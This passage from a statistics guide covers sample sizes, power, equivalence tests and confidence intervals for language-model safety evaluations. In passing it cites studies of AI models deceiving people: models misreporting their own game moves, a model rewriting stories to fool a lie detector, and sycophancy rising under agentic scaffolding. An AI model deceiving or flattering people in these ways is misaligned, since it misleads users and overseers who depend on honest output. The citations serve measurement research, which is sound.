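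Other fields with noisy training need similar numbers of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds per configuration, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which studies speech models, found that the required number of seeds varied by more than a factor of two with the amount of training data. Its estimates come from six runs, and the paper treats them as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

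Adding seeds also helps only up to a limit set by the number of items. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares game-playing agents with and without memory on 64 test maps. Estimating the gap between them to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for a claim about those maps, but 178 for a claim about similar maps. Reducing each run to a yes-or-no verdict also increases the number of seeds needed. In the same paper, detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learn the task takes 93 seeds.

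Researchers sometimes pair training runs as well as items. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) compares training methods using runs with the same seed, and therefore the same initial weights and data order. This helps only if seeds that score high with one method also tend to score high with the other. Chang and colleagues' reruns diverged almost as far as runs from different seeds, which suggests that sharing a seed may help little for language models. Fine-tuning the same set of base models with both recipes is more promising, because the differences between pretraining runs then largely cancel.

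Pairing runs also leaves fewer degrees of freedom. Three pairs leave only two, so the multiplier for a 95% t interval is 4.30. A two-sided sign test on three pairs can't give a p-value below 0.25, and it needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level.

### Simulating power from a pilot

Formulas become awkward when clusters differ in size, answers are missing or the analysis uses a logistic mixed model. A team can then find the power by simulation:

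1. Fit a statistical model to the pilot data.
2. Choose a design and a true difference between the recipes.
3. Draw new seeds, items and interactions from the fitted model, and generate a label for every answer.
4. Analyse the simulated data exactly as the team plans to analyse the real data, and record whether the difference is significant.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
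6. Set the true difference to zero and repeat. The share of significant results should now be close to 5%.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Step 6 checks the analysis, and an analysis that ignored the seeds in the running example would fail it badly.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) provides a full example. Human participants and a language model rewrote true and false personal stories to fool an automatic lie detector, with up to ten attempts per story. The main question was whether the gap between humans and the language model depended on whether the story was true or false, which is an interaction between attacker and truthfulness in the statistical model.

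The power analysis began with a pilot of 386 attack sequences, each consisting of one attacker's attempts on one story. A multilevel model with stories nested in topics was fitted to the pilot data, and its estimates were treated as the true values when simulating 1,000 datasets for each candidate sample size. One set of simulations kept the pilot's topics and stories, while the other used the planned pool of 262 stories and varied the number of topics.

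| Stories | Attacks per story | Total sequences | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as pilot | 2 | 304 | 0.76 |
| Same as pilot | 3 | 456 | 0.93 |
| Same as pilot | 4 | 608 | 0.97 |
| Planned pool | 2 | 524 | 0.96 |
| Planned pool | 3 | 786 | above 0.99 |

With the interaction set to zero, the false positive rate was close to 5% in both sets. Pfründer and colleagues also allowed for the chance that the pilot had exaggerated the effect. If the effect was half the pilot's estimate, they needed 1,216 sequences with the pilot's stories to reach 80% power, and 1,310 sequences from the planned pool gave 87% power. If it was a quarter of the estimate, no sample size they tried was large enough.

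They aimed for 650 sequences, expecting to exclude about 10%, and collected 660. They excluded 24%, mostly because people's rewrites had changed the meaning of the story or the model's rewrites were too short, which left 501. They also planned for a 5% significance level but reported results at 1%. By a normal approximation, the stricter level lowers the power of 0.93 in the table to about 0.81. If the true effect had been half the pilot's, 501 sequences would have given a power of only about 22%. Neither change mattered because the interaction was very large, at 13 standard errors. A team with a smaller effect would not have that margin, so it should simulate power using the significance level it will report and a pessimistic exclusion rate.

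The simulations varied the effect but kept the pilot's variance estimates. For a comparison of recipes, the team should also repeat the simulations with a cautiously high value for the seed variance component.

### Calculations that assume independent answers

Standard power calculators assume that observations are independent. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used one to plan a comparison between chatbots' public websites and their programming interfaces. They calculated that they needed 796 observations per condition to detect a rise in sycophantic answers from 50% to 57%. The study used 1,000 prompts, each submitted once through the programming interface and three times through the website, and the analysis clustered the answers by prompt. They describe the calculation as an approximate benchmark because it assumed independence.

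The assumption can make the power estimate either too low or too high here. Both conditions used the same prompts, so pairing should make the study more powerful than the calculator estimates. But each prompt has three website answers, so 3,000 answers amount to fewer than 3,000 independent observations. The calculation also used a 5% significance level, while the main analysis corrected for 12 tests. That correction alone raises the required sample size from 796 to about 1,400 per condition.

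Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested whether models misreport their own moves in simple two-player games. They calculated that a one-sided test would need 138 trials per condition for 80% power to detect a standardised effect of 0.3, such as a rise from 20% to 33%. A two-sided test would have needed 175. They ran 144 trials, with three answers to each of 48 orderings of the same prompt.

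Those 48 orderings are all the ways to arrange four outcomes and two options, so the study covers every possible ordering. Treating the trials as independent therefore does not undermine a claim about this particular game. For a claim about competitive games in general, however, each condition contains only one item. More trials would not fix this problem, and a power calculator would not reveal it.

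### Claims of no difference

Developers often want to show that a change did not make a model less safe. A non-significant difference doesn't show this, because a small enough test will find no significant difference between any two models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that compressing a model loses almost nothing, and recommends an equivalence test.

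The evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. Two one-sided tests check whether the data rule out a difference as large as the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out an increase in harmful compliance as large as the margin, and sets no limit on a decrease. It usually fits a safety decision better than an equivalence test and needs less data. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires a margin of 2.49 standard errors for non-inferiority and 2.93 for equivalence.

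In the running example, comparing two trained models with five answers per item and a margin of 2 points takes about 890 items for a non-inferiority test and about 1,230 for an equivalence test. Comparing two recipes at the same margin, with 200 items and one answer per item from each model, would take about 176 trained models per recipe for non-inferiority. With 200 items, no number of models would be enough for equivalence, because the item × recipe term alone is too large.

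The meaning of an equivalence result depends on the chosen margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests whether safety scores change when a model runs inside different agent frameworks. It sets the margin at 2 points, which it treats as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Four of its 12 comparisons showed equivalence within that margin. The overall effect of one framework, ReAct, was statistically significant but also equivalent to zero within the margin. This can happen because a precise test can detect a difference too small to matter.

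*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. Twelve models performed equivalently in the two languages under that margin, although four showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points. The margin matches the tolerance of the puzzles' difficulty levels, but it would be too wide for harmful compliance, where it would allow a rise from 20% to almost 30%. Low rates of harm need even smaller margins. An evaluator should fix the margin before seeing the data and justify it by the decision at stake.

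### Many categories of harm

Safety tests usually report several categories, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. If a team runs ten independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.5%. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.5%, the next smallest with 5%/9, the next with 5%/8 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, and Holm's never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni.

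A Bonferroni correction for ten tests raises the minimum detectable effect by 30%, or requires 70% more items to keep it the same. Splitting the items among categories raises the detectable effect much more. If the team's 200 items cover ten categories equally, each has only 20. For two trained models with five answers per item, the detectable effect rises from 4.7 points overall to 15 in a single category, and to nearly 20 with the correction.

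Correcting for multiple tests often changes conclusions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes a reanalysis of a public leaderboard in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) planned a one-sided test against a margin on 527 mathematics questions. If the true difference was zero, the test had 52% power, which fell to 19% after correction for 13 tests.

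Corrections reduce false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a rise in harm may be worse. One sensible approach is to name a single primary comparison in advance and use the uncorrected category results to decide where to collect more data. If a release requires every category to pass a non-inferiority test, no correction is necessary, because a false approval requires an unsafe category to pass its own test. But a safe model has to pass all ten tests. If the categories are independent and each test has 80% power, it would do so only 11% of the time. An 80% chance of passing all ten requires about 98% power in each.

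### Stopping early

An evaluator can save money by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, this raises the false positive rate because each look is another chance for a false positive. Five equally spaced looks at the 5% level produce a false positive about 14% of the time. *CELEUS* (2026) gives the same warning about ordinary confidence intervals and uses intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops, though they are wider at any fixed sample size. A simpler choice is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. For five looks, a threshold of 2.41 standard errors keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

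Early stopping shortens a test most when one model is clearly worse than the other. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that two models that perform similarly may need almost the full test.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes stopping an evaluation once a Bayesian estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. It justifies this by noting that a posterior distribution does not depend on the stopping rule. This property doesn't guarantee a 5% false positive rate if the evaluator stops as soon as one model looks better. The method also assumes that the items are in random order. If the easy requests come first, stopping early will give a biased rate.

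The same methods can apply to training runs when comparing recipes. The team could train three models with each recipe, test the difference at a strict threshold, and train more models only if the result is unclear. Sampling more answers from the first models wouldn't be a substitute for training more.

### Power computed from the observed effect

Some papers calculate power after the experiment, using the difference they found as the true one. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, reports an "achieved power" above 0.99 for a 12.8-point shift with z = 5.72. This figure adds nothing to the p-value, because for a two-sided test at the 5% level, power computed this way is almost exactly the probability that a standard normal variable falls below |z| − 1.96. A result with p = 0.05 always has an achieved power of 50%, and any non-significant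 result has less.

Any mistake in the standard error also makes the power calculation wrong. Jittham treats its 1,200 judgments per condition as independent, but they come from six models judging the same 200 statements. The paper also reports that 200 judgments per group give 80% power to detect a standardised effect of 0.28. This figure is more useful because it depends on the design and not on the result, but it also assumes independence.

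Power can still help explain a disappointing result if the researcher chooses the effect size on other grounds. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) estimates how often its test would have detected a worst case 1.5 times as bad as that of the proposed method. Simulations that resampled the five original seeds gave a power of 0.33 with five seeds, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with fifteen. The original five-seed test found no significant difference, but a later test with fifteen seeds found one. The power estimates are probably somewhat high, because resampling only five values understates the spread across seeds.

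Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Card and colleagues found in 2020 that comparisons on GLUE, then a standard set of language tests, were underpowered and that the effects reported from such comparisons were exaggerated. In the running example, if two recipes truly differ by 5 points and the team trains one model with each, it has a 19% chance of a significant result. The measured difference must exceed 9 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true difference by at least 80%.

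## Small test sets and low rates of harm

The interval and power formulas in the preceding sections assume that a score would be roughly normally distributed if the team repeated the evaluation. This assumption is reasonable for 200 items and a harmful rate of 20%. It fails for tests with few items, and for tests of any ordinary size when harmful answers are rare.

### Why the normal approximation fails

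Suppose a model gives one answer to each of 200 independent requests, and its true rate of harmful answers is 1%. Such tests yield two harmful answers on average, but 13% of them yield none. The usual standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), where p̂ is the measured rate and N is the number of items. If p̂ is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bootstrapping 200 harmless answers gives the same interval.

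The interval is also unreliable when the count is small but not zero. If a test finds too few harmful answers by chance, the standard error is also too small, so the interval is narrowest when the measured rate of harm is lowest. For rates of a few percent or less, coverage depends almost entirely on the expected number of harmful answers, which is the number of items times the true rate.

| Expected harmful answers | How often the usual 95% interval contains the true rate |
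|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | 95% |

The coverage of a 95% confidence interval changes unevenly because the number of harmful answers is always a whole number. Coverage stays within a few percentage points of 95% when the expected number of harmful answers is above 20. The running example has 200 items and a harm rate of 20%, so the expected number is 40.

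### Better intervals for small counts

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation to test the usual 95% intervals, which rely on the normal approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse with fewer questions, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

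For a single model and independent questions, they recommend either of two alternatives. The Wilson interval tests every candidate rate using that candidate's own standard error, and keeps those within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

The Bayesian alternative starts from a uniform prior. After k harmful answers out of N, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + N − k, and the interval is its middle 95%. A third method, the exact or Clopper-Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities to exclude rates at which a count this low or lower, or this high or higher, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues consider this interval wider than necessary.

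| Harmful answers | Usual interval | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0.12% to 16.1% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.88% | 0% to 1.83% | 0.01% to 1.82% |
| 2 of 200 | −0.38% to 2.38% | 0.27% to 3.57% | 0.12% to 3.57% | 0.31% to 3.55% |

The simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. In further simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. The simulation also provides little information about rare harm. Only 2% of uniformly drawn rates lie below 2%, so the much lower coverage at those rates has little effect on the average of 92.5%. With 100 items and a true rate of 1%, the usual interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

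The Wilson interval has its own weakness at very low rates. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data*, a statistics tutorial, notes that its coverage can depart from the nominal level for some rates very close to 0 or 1, while the exact interval always has at least nominal coverage. With 200 items and a true rate just under 0.09%, a single harmful answer puts the whole Wilson interval above the true rate, so coverage drops to 84%. These misses overstate the harm, which is less dangerous in a safety test than understating it.

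Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 10 to 300 questions, clustered in groups of five. Clustered standard errors gave poor coverage on the smaller tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. To compare two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates both success rates and the correlation between the models' results. Treating the two models as independent is easier but usually gives wider intervals. The slowest of these calculations took 0.2 seconds.

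### Where the simple formulas are good enough

Miller prefers the simple formulas. He argues that the central limit theorem applies to any test with many questions and scores of finite variance, and that bootstrapping is unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. His examples include HumanEval, which has only 164 questions, though he advises at least 1,000 for new tests.

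Both sides accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a minimum size because it depends on the context. They argue that the better methods take almost no extra effort and perform no worse on large tests. In the disputed range of a few hundred questions, the choice of method makes little difference if the rate is moderate. For a model that solves 137 of 164 problems, the normal approximation gives an interval of 77.9% to 89.2%, and the Wilson method gives 77.1% to 88.4%.

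When harm is rare, the number of questions is a poor guide to whether a test is large enough. A test with 1,000 items meets Miller's advice, but if the true rate is 0.1%, it has a 37% chance of finding no harmful answers, which gives an estimated standard error of zero. Using the Wilson or exact interval for every individual rate avoids having to judge whether the test is large enough.

### What zero harmful answers can show

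If a model's true rate is p, the probability of no harmful answers to n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. For 0 of 520, Kaur calculates an exact one-sided bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 0.71%, because it allows only 2.5% for error on that side, so a report should state which it uses. Similar rules give one-sided bounds of about 4.7/n after one harmful answer, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

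In Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, four of 328 prompts were flagged. The usual interval for the share of flagged prompts is 0.03% to 2.4%, while Kaur gives the exact two-sided interval as 0.33% to 3.09%.

These bounds depend on the judge's labels being correct. If the judge catches 80% of harmful answers, finding 0 in 520 gives an upper bound of 0.72% on the true rate instead of 0.57%. The bounds also apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared the text of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

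A low average rate of harm doesn't rule out a high rate on a particular request. Even after five harmless answers to one request, the upper bound on the rate of harm for that request is 45%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. With one greedy answer per request, all but one of the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1.6% of the requests. Sampling 10,000 answers per request increased the number of requests with at least one harmful answer by a factor of 6 to 60 and changed the safety ranking of some models.

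### Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%

Showing that one model is safer than another takes far more data than bounding a single rate. Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%, with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each model answers its own set of independent prompts once, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

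For harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the variances are 0.0099 and 0.004975 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is 7.85 × 0.014875/0.000025, or about 4,670 prompts per model. With that many prompts, one model would give about 47 harmful answers and the other about 23, enough for the normal approximation to work. A one-sided test would need 3,679 prompts per model. If the starting rate is ten times lower, detecting a halving takes roughly ten times as many prompts, so a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% needs about 47,000 per model.

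Using the same prompts for both models can reduce these numbers. In the best case, every prompt that defeats the safer model also defeats the other, and about 1,600 prompts are enough. Because the two models' results differ on so few prompts, the evaluator should use the exact version of McNemar's test, which calculates the p-value from coin-toss probabilities instead of a normal approximation.

*SafeStart* (2026) uses this exact test to study whether language models become less safe when fewer of their subnetworks are active. To assess non-inferiority, it uses the Tango interval, a counterpart of the Wilson interval for paired differences, with a margin of 3 percentage points. If a model's harmful rate is 1%, that margin would allow the rate to rise to 4%.

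Comparisons are also difficult when one model gives no harmful answers. Suppose an old model gives 5 harmful answers to 520 prompts and a new one gives none. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.06. With independent uniform priors, the Bayesian probability that the new model has the lower rate is about 98%. A regression model can fail here, because a rate of zero corresponds to a coefficient of minus infinity. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, a study of methods for medical data, found that in such cases Bayesian binomial regression gave very narrow intervals concentrated near zero. It recommends putting the prior on the two proportions directly.

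### An audit of eight safety test suites

In July 2026, Kaur applied both standards to eight widely used test suites. The audit simulated how often a suite of each size would detect a 50% reduction in the rate of harm. It did not measure any model, but assumed the same starting rates for every suite, 1% for a frontier model and 8% for a common category of harm. Half of the suites reached 80% power at the 8% rate, and none did at the 1% rate.

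The table lists four of the suites. The last two columns show how often a model with the stated rate would give no harmful answers.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect 1% falling to 0.5% | No harmful answers at 1% | No harmful answers at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

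The power figures match a one-sided test. A two-sided test would lower the power to about 15% for AdvBench and about 47% for SafetyBench. As Kaur acknowledges, two of the rows only illustrate test-set size, because XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test for needless refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

AdvBench is therefore too small to compare two models at these rates, but it can put an upper bound on one model's rate. If a model gives no harmful answers to its 520 prompts, a true rate of 1% is implausible. This result is only weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%, because a model with that rate would give no harmful answers more than half the time. Keeping the chance of such a result below 5% takes 299 prompts if the true rate is 1% and roughly 3,000 if it is 0.1%. Seven of the eight suites have enough prompts for the 1% rate, but none has enough for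 0.1%.

A team planning to show that a rate is below 1% should also check how often a good model would pass. With 299 prompts and no harmful answers allowed, a model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass only 74% of the time. With 473 prompts and one harmful answer allowed, that model would pass 92% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 1% would be about as likely to pass as before. The larger test still uses only about a tenth of the prompts per model that the comparison needs.

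### Clustering and the beta-binomial model

Related prompts weaken both kinds of claim. Suppose again that AdvBench's 520 prompts form 130 groups of four with an intraclass correlation of 0.25, which gives a design effect of 1.75. Comparing two models on separate sets of such prompts would then take about 8,200 prompts per model instead of 4,670. Clustering also makes a test more likely to find no harmful answers at any given rate of harm, because the harmful answers are concentrated in a few groups and the test may include none of those groups.

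Kaur describes putting the effective sample size of 297 into the exact formula as a first-order heuristic and advises against using it for final bounds. The design effect describes the variance of an average, but the bound depends on the probability that every group is free of harmful answers. The exact formula also assumes a whole number of independent trials, but an effective sample size is not a count of trials and is usually not a whole number.

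The beta-binomial model calculates that probability directly. Each group has its own harmful rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean μ, and the answers within the group are independent given that rate. With an intraclass correlation of ρ, let s = (1 − ρ)/ρ. The probability that a group of four has no harmful answers is

(1 − μ) × (1 − sμ/(s + 1)) × (1 − sμ/(s + 2)) × (1 − sμ/(s + 3))

Raising this to the power of 130 gives the probability of no harmful answers in the whole test, which is 2.4% at a true rate of 1% and ρ = 0.25. Using the effective sample size instead gives just over 5%, which would wrongly suggest that the test narrowly misses the 5% standard. The next table gives the one-sided 95% upper bounds after 520 harmless answers.

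| Intraclass correlation | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.25 | 1.00% | 0.81% |
| 0.5 | 1.43% | 1.10% |
| 1 | 2.28% | 2.28% |

When the count of harmful answers isn't zero, the beta-binomial model also uses how those answers are spread across groups, which an effective sample size ignores. Four harmful answers in one group suggest a single weak spot, while four in separate groups suggest a more general problem, and the model's estimate of ρ differs between the two cases.

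The same calculation works for repeated answers, with each item as a group. If the team in the running example had found no harmful answers among its 1,000, treating the answers as independent would give an upper bound of 0.30% on the rate of harm, and counting only the 200 items would give 1.49%. With the example's intraclass correlation of 0.567, the beta-binomial bound is 0.72%.

An evaluator can't estimate the intraclass correlation, ρ, from a test with no harmful answers, because there is no variation to divide between and within groups. The evaluator has to take ρ from a similar test or report the bound on the rate of harm for several values of ρ. A Bayesian model also needs an assumption about ρ, in the form of a prior. The clustered model that Bowyer and colleagues recommend is a beta-binomial whose prior gives ρ only about a one in 8,000 chance of being below 0.1. An evaluator whose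 prompts are only loosely related should replace that prior, because it will make the intervals too wide.

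## Dividing a fixed budget among seeds, prompt variants, items and answers

A team that has estimated its variance components can calculate the standard error of any design before running it. The team also needs to know the cost of a training run, a new request and one more answer, because these differ greatly. It can then choose the design with the smallest standard error within its budget.

### Answers per item

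It is convenient to measure every price in graded answers, where one unit is the cost of generating an answer and having the judge label it. Suppose that writing and checking a new harmful request costs 20 units. For one trained model and one wording, with N items and K answers to each, the two quantities to trade off are

Cost = N × (item cost + K × answer cost)

Variance = (between-item variance + answer variance/K) / N

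Multiplying them together removes N:

Cost × variance = (item cost + K × answer cost) × (between-item variance + answer variance/K)

For a fixed budget, the smallest product gives the smallest variance, so the best K is the same for a large budget as for a small one. Expanding the product gives four terms, and only two of them depend on K. One is K × answer cost × between-item variance, which grows with K. The other is item cost × answer variance/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

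K = √[(item cost / answer cost) × (answer variance / between-item variance)]

This is an old result from medical statistics. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the same formula for the number of patients to recruit in each clinic, based on the cost per clinic and the cost per patient.

In the running example, K is √(20 × 0.0687/0.09), or 3.9. The team's original design of 200 items with five answers each uses 200 × 25 = 5,000 units, and the table shows other ways to divide the same budget.

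| Answers per item (K) | Items affordable | Standard error, this model and wording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 227 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 208 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 167 | 2.41 |
| 20 | 125 | 2.73 |

Any number of answers per item from three to six gives close to the minimum standard error, so a rough estimate of the prices is good enough.

If items are free, the formula gives K = 0, but each item needs at least one answer, so the best K is 1. This applies to a team that samples from a large public test set or generates requests automatically. The team should still take a second answer on a few dozen items to estimate the answer variance.

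The supply of items can also run out. If the team has 200 requests and no way to get more, it should use all of them and spend the rest of the budget on answers, regardless of the formula's result. The same holds when the claim is about one fixed benchmark. Sampling N of its M items leaves an item error of between-item variance × (1/N − 1/M). Since the 1/M term is constant, the best K doesn't change until the team has used every item. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) derive a criterion for splitting calls between items and repeats when the target is fixed, assuming the variances are known.

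### Answers per trained model

The same argument applies one level up, with trained models in place of items. Suppose the set of items is already settled and each model gives n answers, each to a different item. The part of the variance that depends on the number of models, S, is

seed/S + (item × seed + answers)/(S × n)

and the cost is S × (training cost + n × answer cost). The best n is therefore

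n = √[(training cost / answer cost) × (item × seed + answers) / seed]

If a training run costs as much as 2,000 graded answers, the best number of answers per model is n = √(2,000 × 0.0787/0.0009), or about 420. With only 200 items, each model has to answer some items more than once, and the best number falls to about 380, or roughly two answers per item.

At 420 answers per model, the team spends 83% of its budget for models and answers on training. If it collected 5,000 answers per model on the same budget, the variance would be 2.4 times as high because the team could afford far fewer models.

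The seed component matters more here than the price, and the team usually knows it less well. If the standard deviation between seeds were 1 point instead of 3, the best n would be three times as large, about 1,250. Using 420 in that case would raise the standard error by about 15%, which is tolerable.

For a claim that extends to new pretraining runs, the rule also gives the number of fine-tuning seeds per base model. Chang and colleagues found standard deviations of 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between fine-tuning seeds. If pretraining costs 100 times as much as fine-tuning, the best number of seeds is √(100 × 2.1²/2.7²), or about eight, compared with one if the costs are ignored.

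### Two ways to spend 1,000 answers

The team's original design put 200 items to one model in one wording, five times each. An alternative with the same 200 items and 1,000 answers uses five models and five wordings. Each model answers every item once, and no two models get the same wording of an item. On the first item, model 1 gets wording 1, model 2 gets wording 2, and so on. On each new item, every model takes the next wording, returning to wording 1 after wording 5, so the pattern repeats every five items. Every pairing of model and wording occurs on 40 items.

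| Source | One model, one wording, five repeats | Five models and five wordings, rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Item by wording | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| Item by seed | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Wording | 0.0004 | 0.00008 |
| Training seed | 0.0009 | 0.00018 |
| Answer sampling | 0.0000687 | 0.0000687 |
| Total variance | 0.00182 | 0.00066 |
| Standard error for the recipe (points) | 4.26 | 2.57 |

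The 95% interval shrinks from ±8.4 to ±5.0 points. A fully crossed design would take 5,000 answers and lower the standard error only to 2.46.

Giving each model its own wording for the whole test would also produce 2.57 in this calculation, but it would be a worse design. The team couldn't tell a compliant model from a permissive wording. Some wordings may also work especially well on some models, an effect the example leaves out. Using one wording per model would average that effect over five model-wording pairings, instead of the 25 in the rotation.

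The rotated design needs four more training runs at 2,000 units each. These cost 8,000 units, eight times as much as all the answers. Including the items, the original design costs 7,000 units and the rotated one 15,000. The team can get part of the improvement without more training by asking the original model each item in five wordings. This requires writing four more templates and lowers the standard error from 4.26 points to 3.77. With only one model, the standard error cannot go below 3.0 points, however many items, wordings and answers the team uses.

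The next table shows what a budget of 15,000 units allows with different numbers of models. Each model answers every item once, and five wordings rotate across the items, which uses a negligible share of the budget.

| Trained models | Items affordable | Standard error for the recipe (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 619 | 3.52 |
| 2 | 500 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 391 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 291 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.57 |
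| 6 | 115 | 3.01 |

Four models are best, but three or five are nearly as good. Five also give a less unreliable estimate of the seed component from the run's own data.

### Rotating judges

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, tested judge rotation on real data. They wanted to estimate the average score that a fixed panel of five judges would give, without running all five on every answer. With five judge calls per question, an evaluator can have all five judges score a single answer, or generate five answers and send each to one judge. The first option leaves answer noise high because it samples only one answer. With the second, choosing judges at random adds noise because some are stricter than others. Taking the judges in turn avoids both problems, because every judge scores equally often and the differences in average strictness cancel.

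On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, rotation gave 27% to 40% less variance than random assignment, depending on the model tested. Zhu and colleagues also checked how often each method put the wrong model in first place, using the ranking from the full panel and all the answers as the reference. This happened 51% of the time with one judge chosen at random for the whole test, 33% with random assignment, 27% with all five judges on one answer, and 20% with rotation.

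Rotation cancels only differences in the judges' average strictness. A judge that is harsh on particular questions still adds noise, and any bias that all five judges share remains in the result. The proof also assumes that every judge costs the same. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) allows for different prices and estimates each judge's noise on each answer as the calls come in. It gives noisier judges less weight, which would favour a judge that is consistently too lenient, so it does not correct the differences in strictness that rotation cancels.

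### Where extra money stopped helping

Messing used his variance components to compare 360 possible designs for the AILuminate safety data. The baseline was the usual practice of 141 items, one judge, one set of judge instructions and no repeats. Using three judges and three sets of instructions lowered the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five sets of instructions and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the baseline and lowered the projected standard error by only a few percent more.

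Spending the ninefold budget on items would have been a poor choice. The reported variance shares imply that using nine times as many items, with one judge and one set of instructions, would lower the standard error by only about a tenth.

The ninefold cost is also avoidable. Messing's candidate designs are all fully crossed. By a rough calculation from the same shares, rotating the nine combinations of judge and instructions over the 141 items would cut the standard error by more than a third with no extra calls. The saving hardly matters in his experiment, where all 50,760 judge calls cost about $12, but it would matter for human raters or for judges that reason at length about long transcripts.

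For the multiple-choice test MMLU, Messing simulated three ways to divide the same number of calls over a pool of 200 questions. The first two plans used a single wording, with three repeats of each question in the first and one in the second. The third used the variance components to set the numbers of questions, wordings and repeats, which meant covering the questions first and then adding wordings. Two thirds of the first plan's calls went to repeats that barely helped. Both single-wording plans stopped improving once they had used all 200 questions, while the third continued to improve and reached about half the error of the second. The third plan's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, against 91% to 93% for the others.

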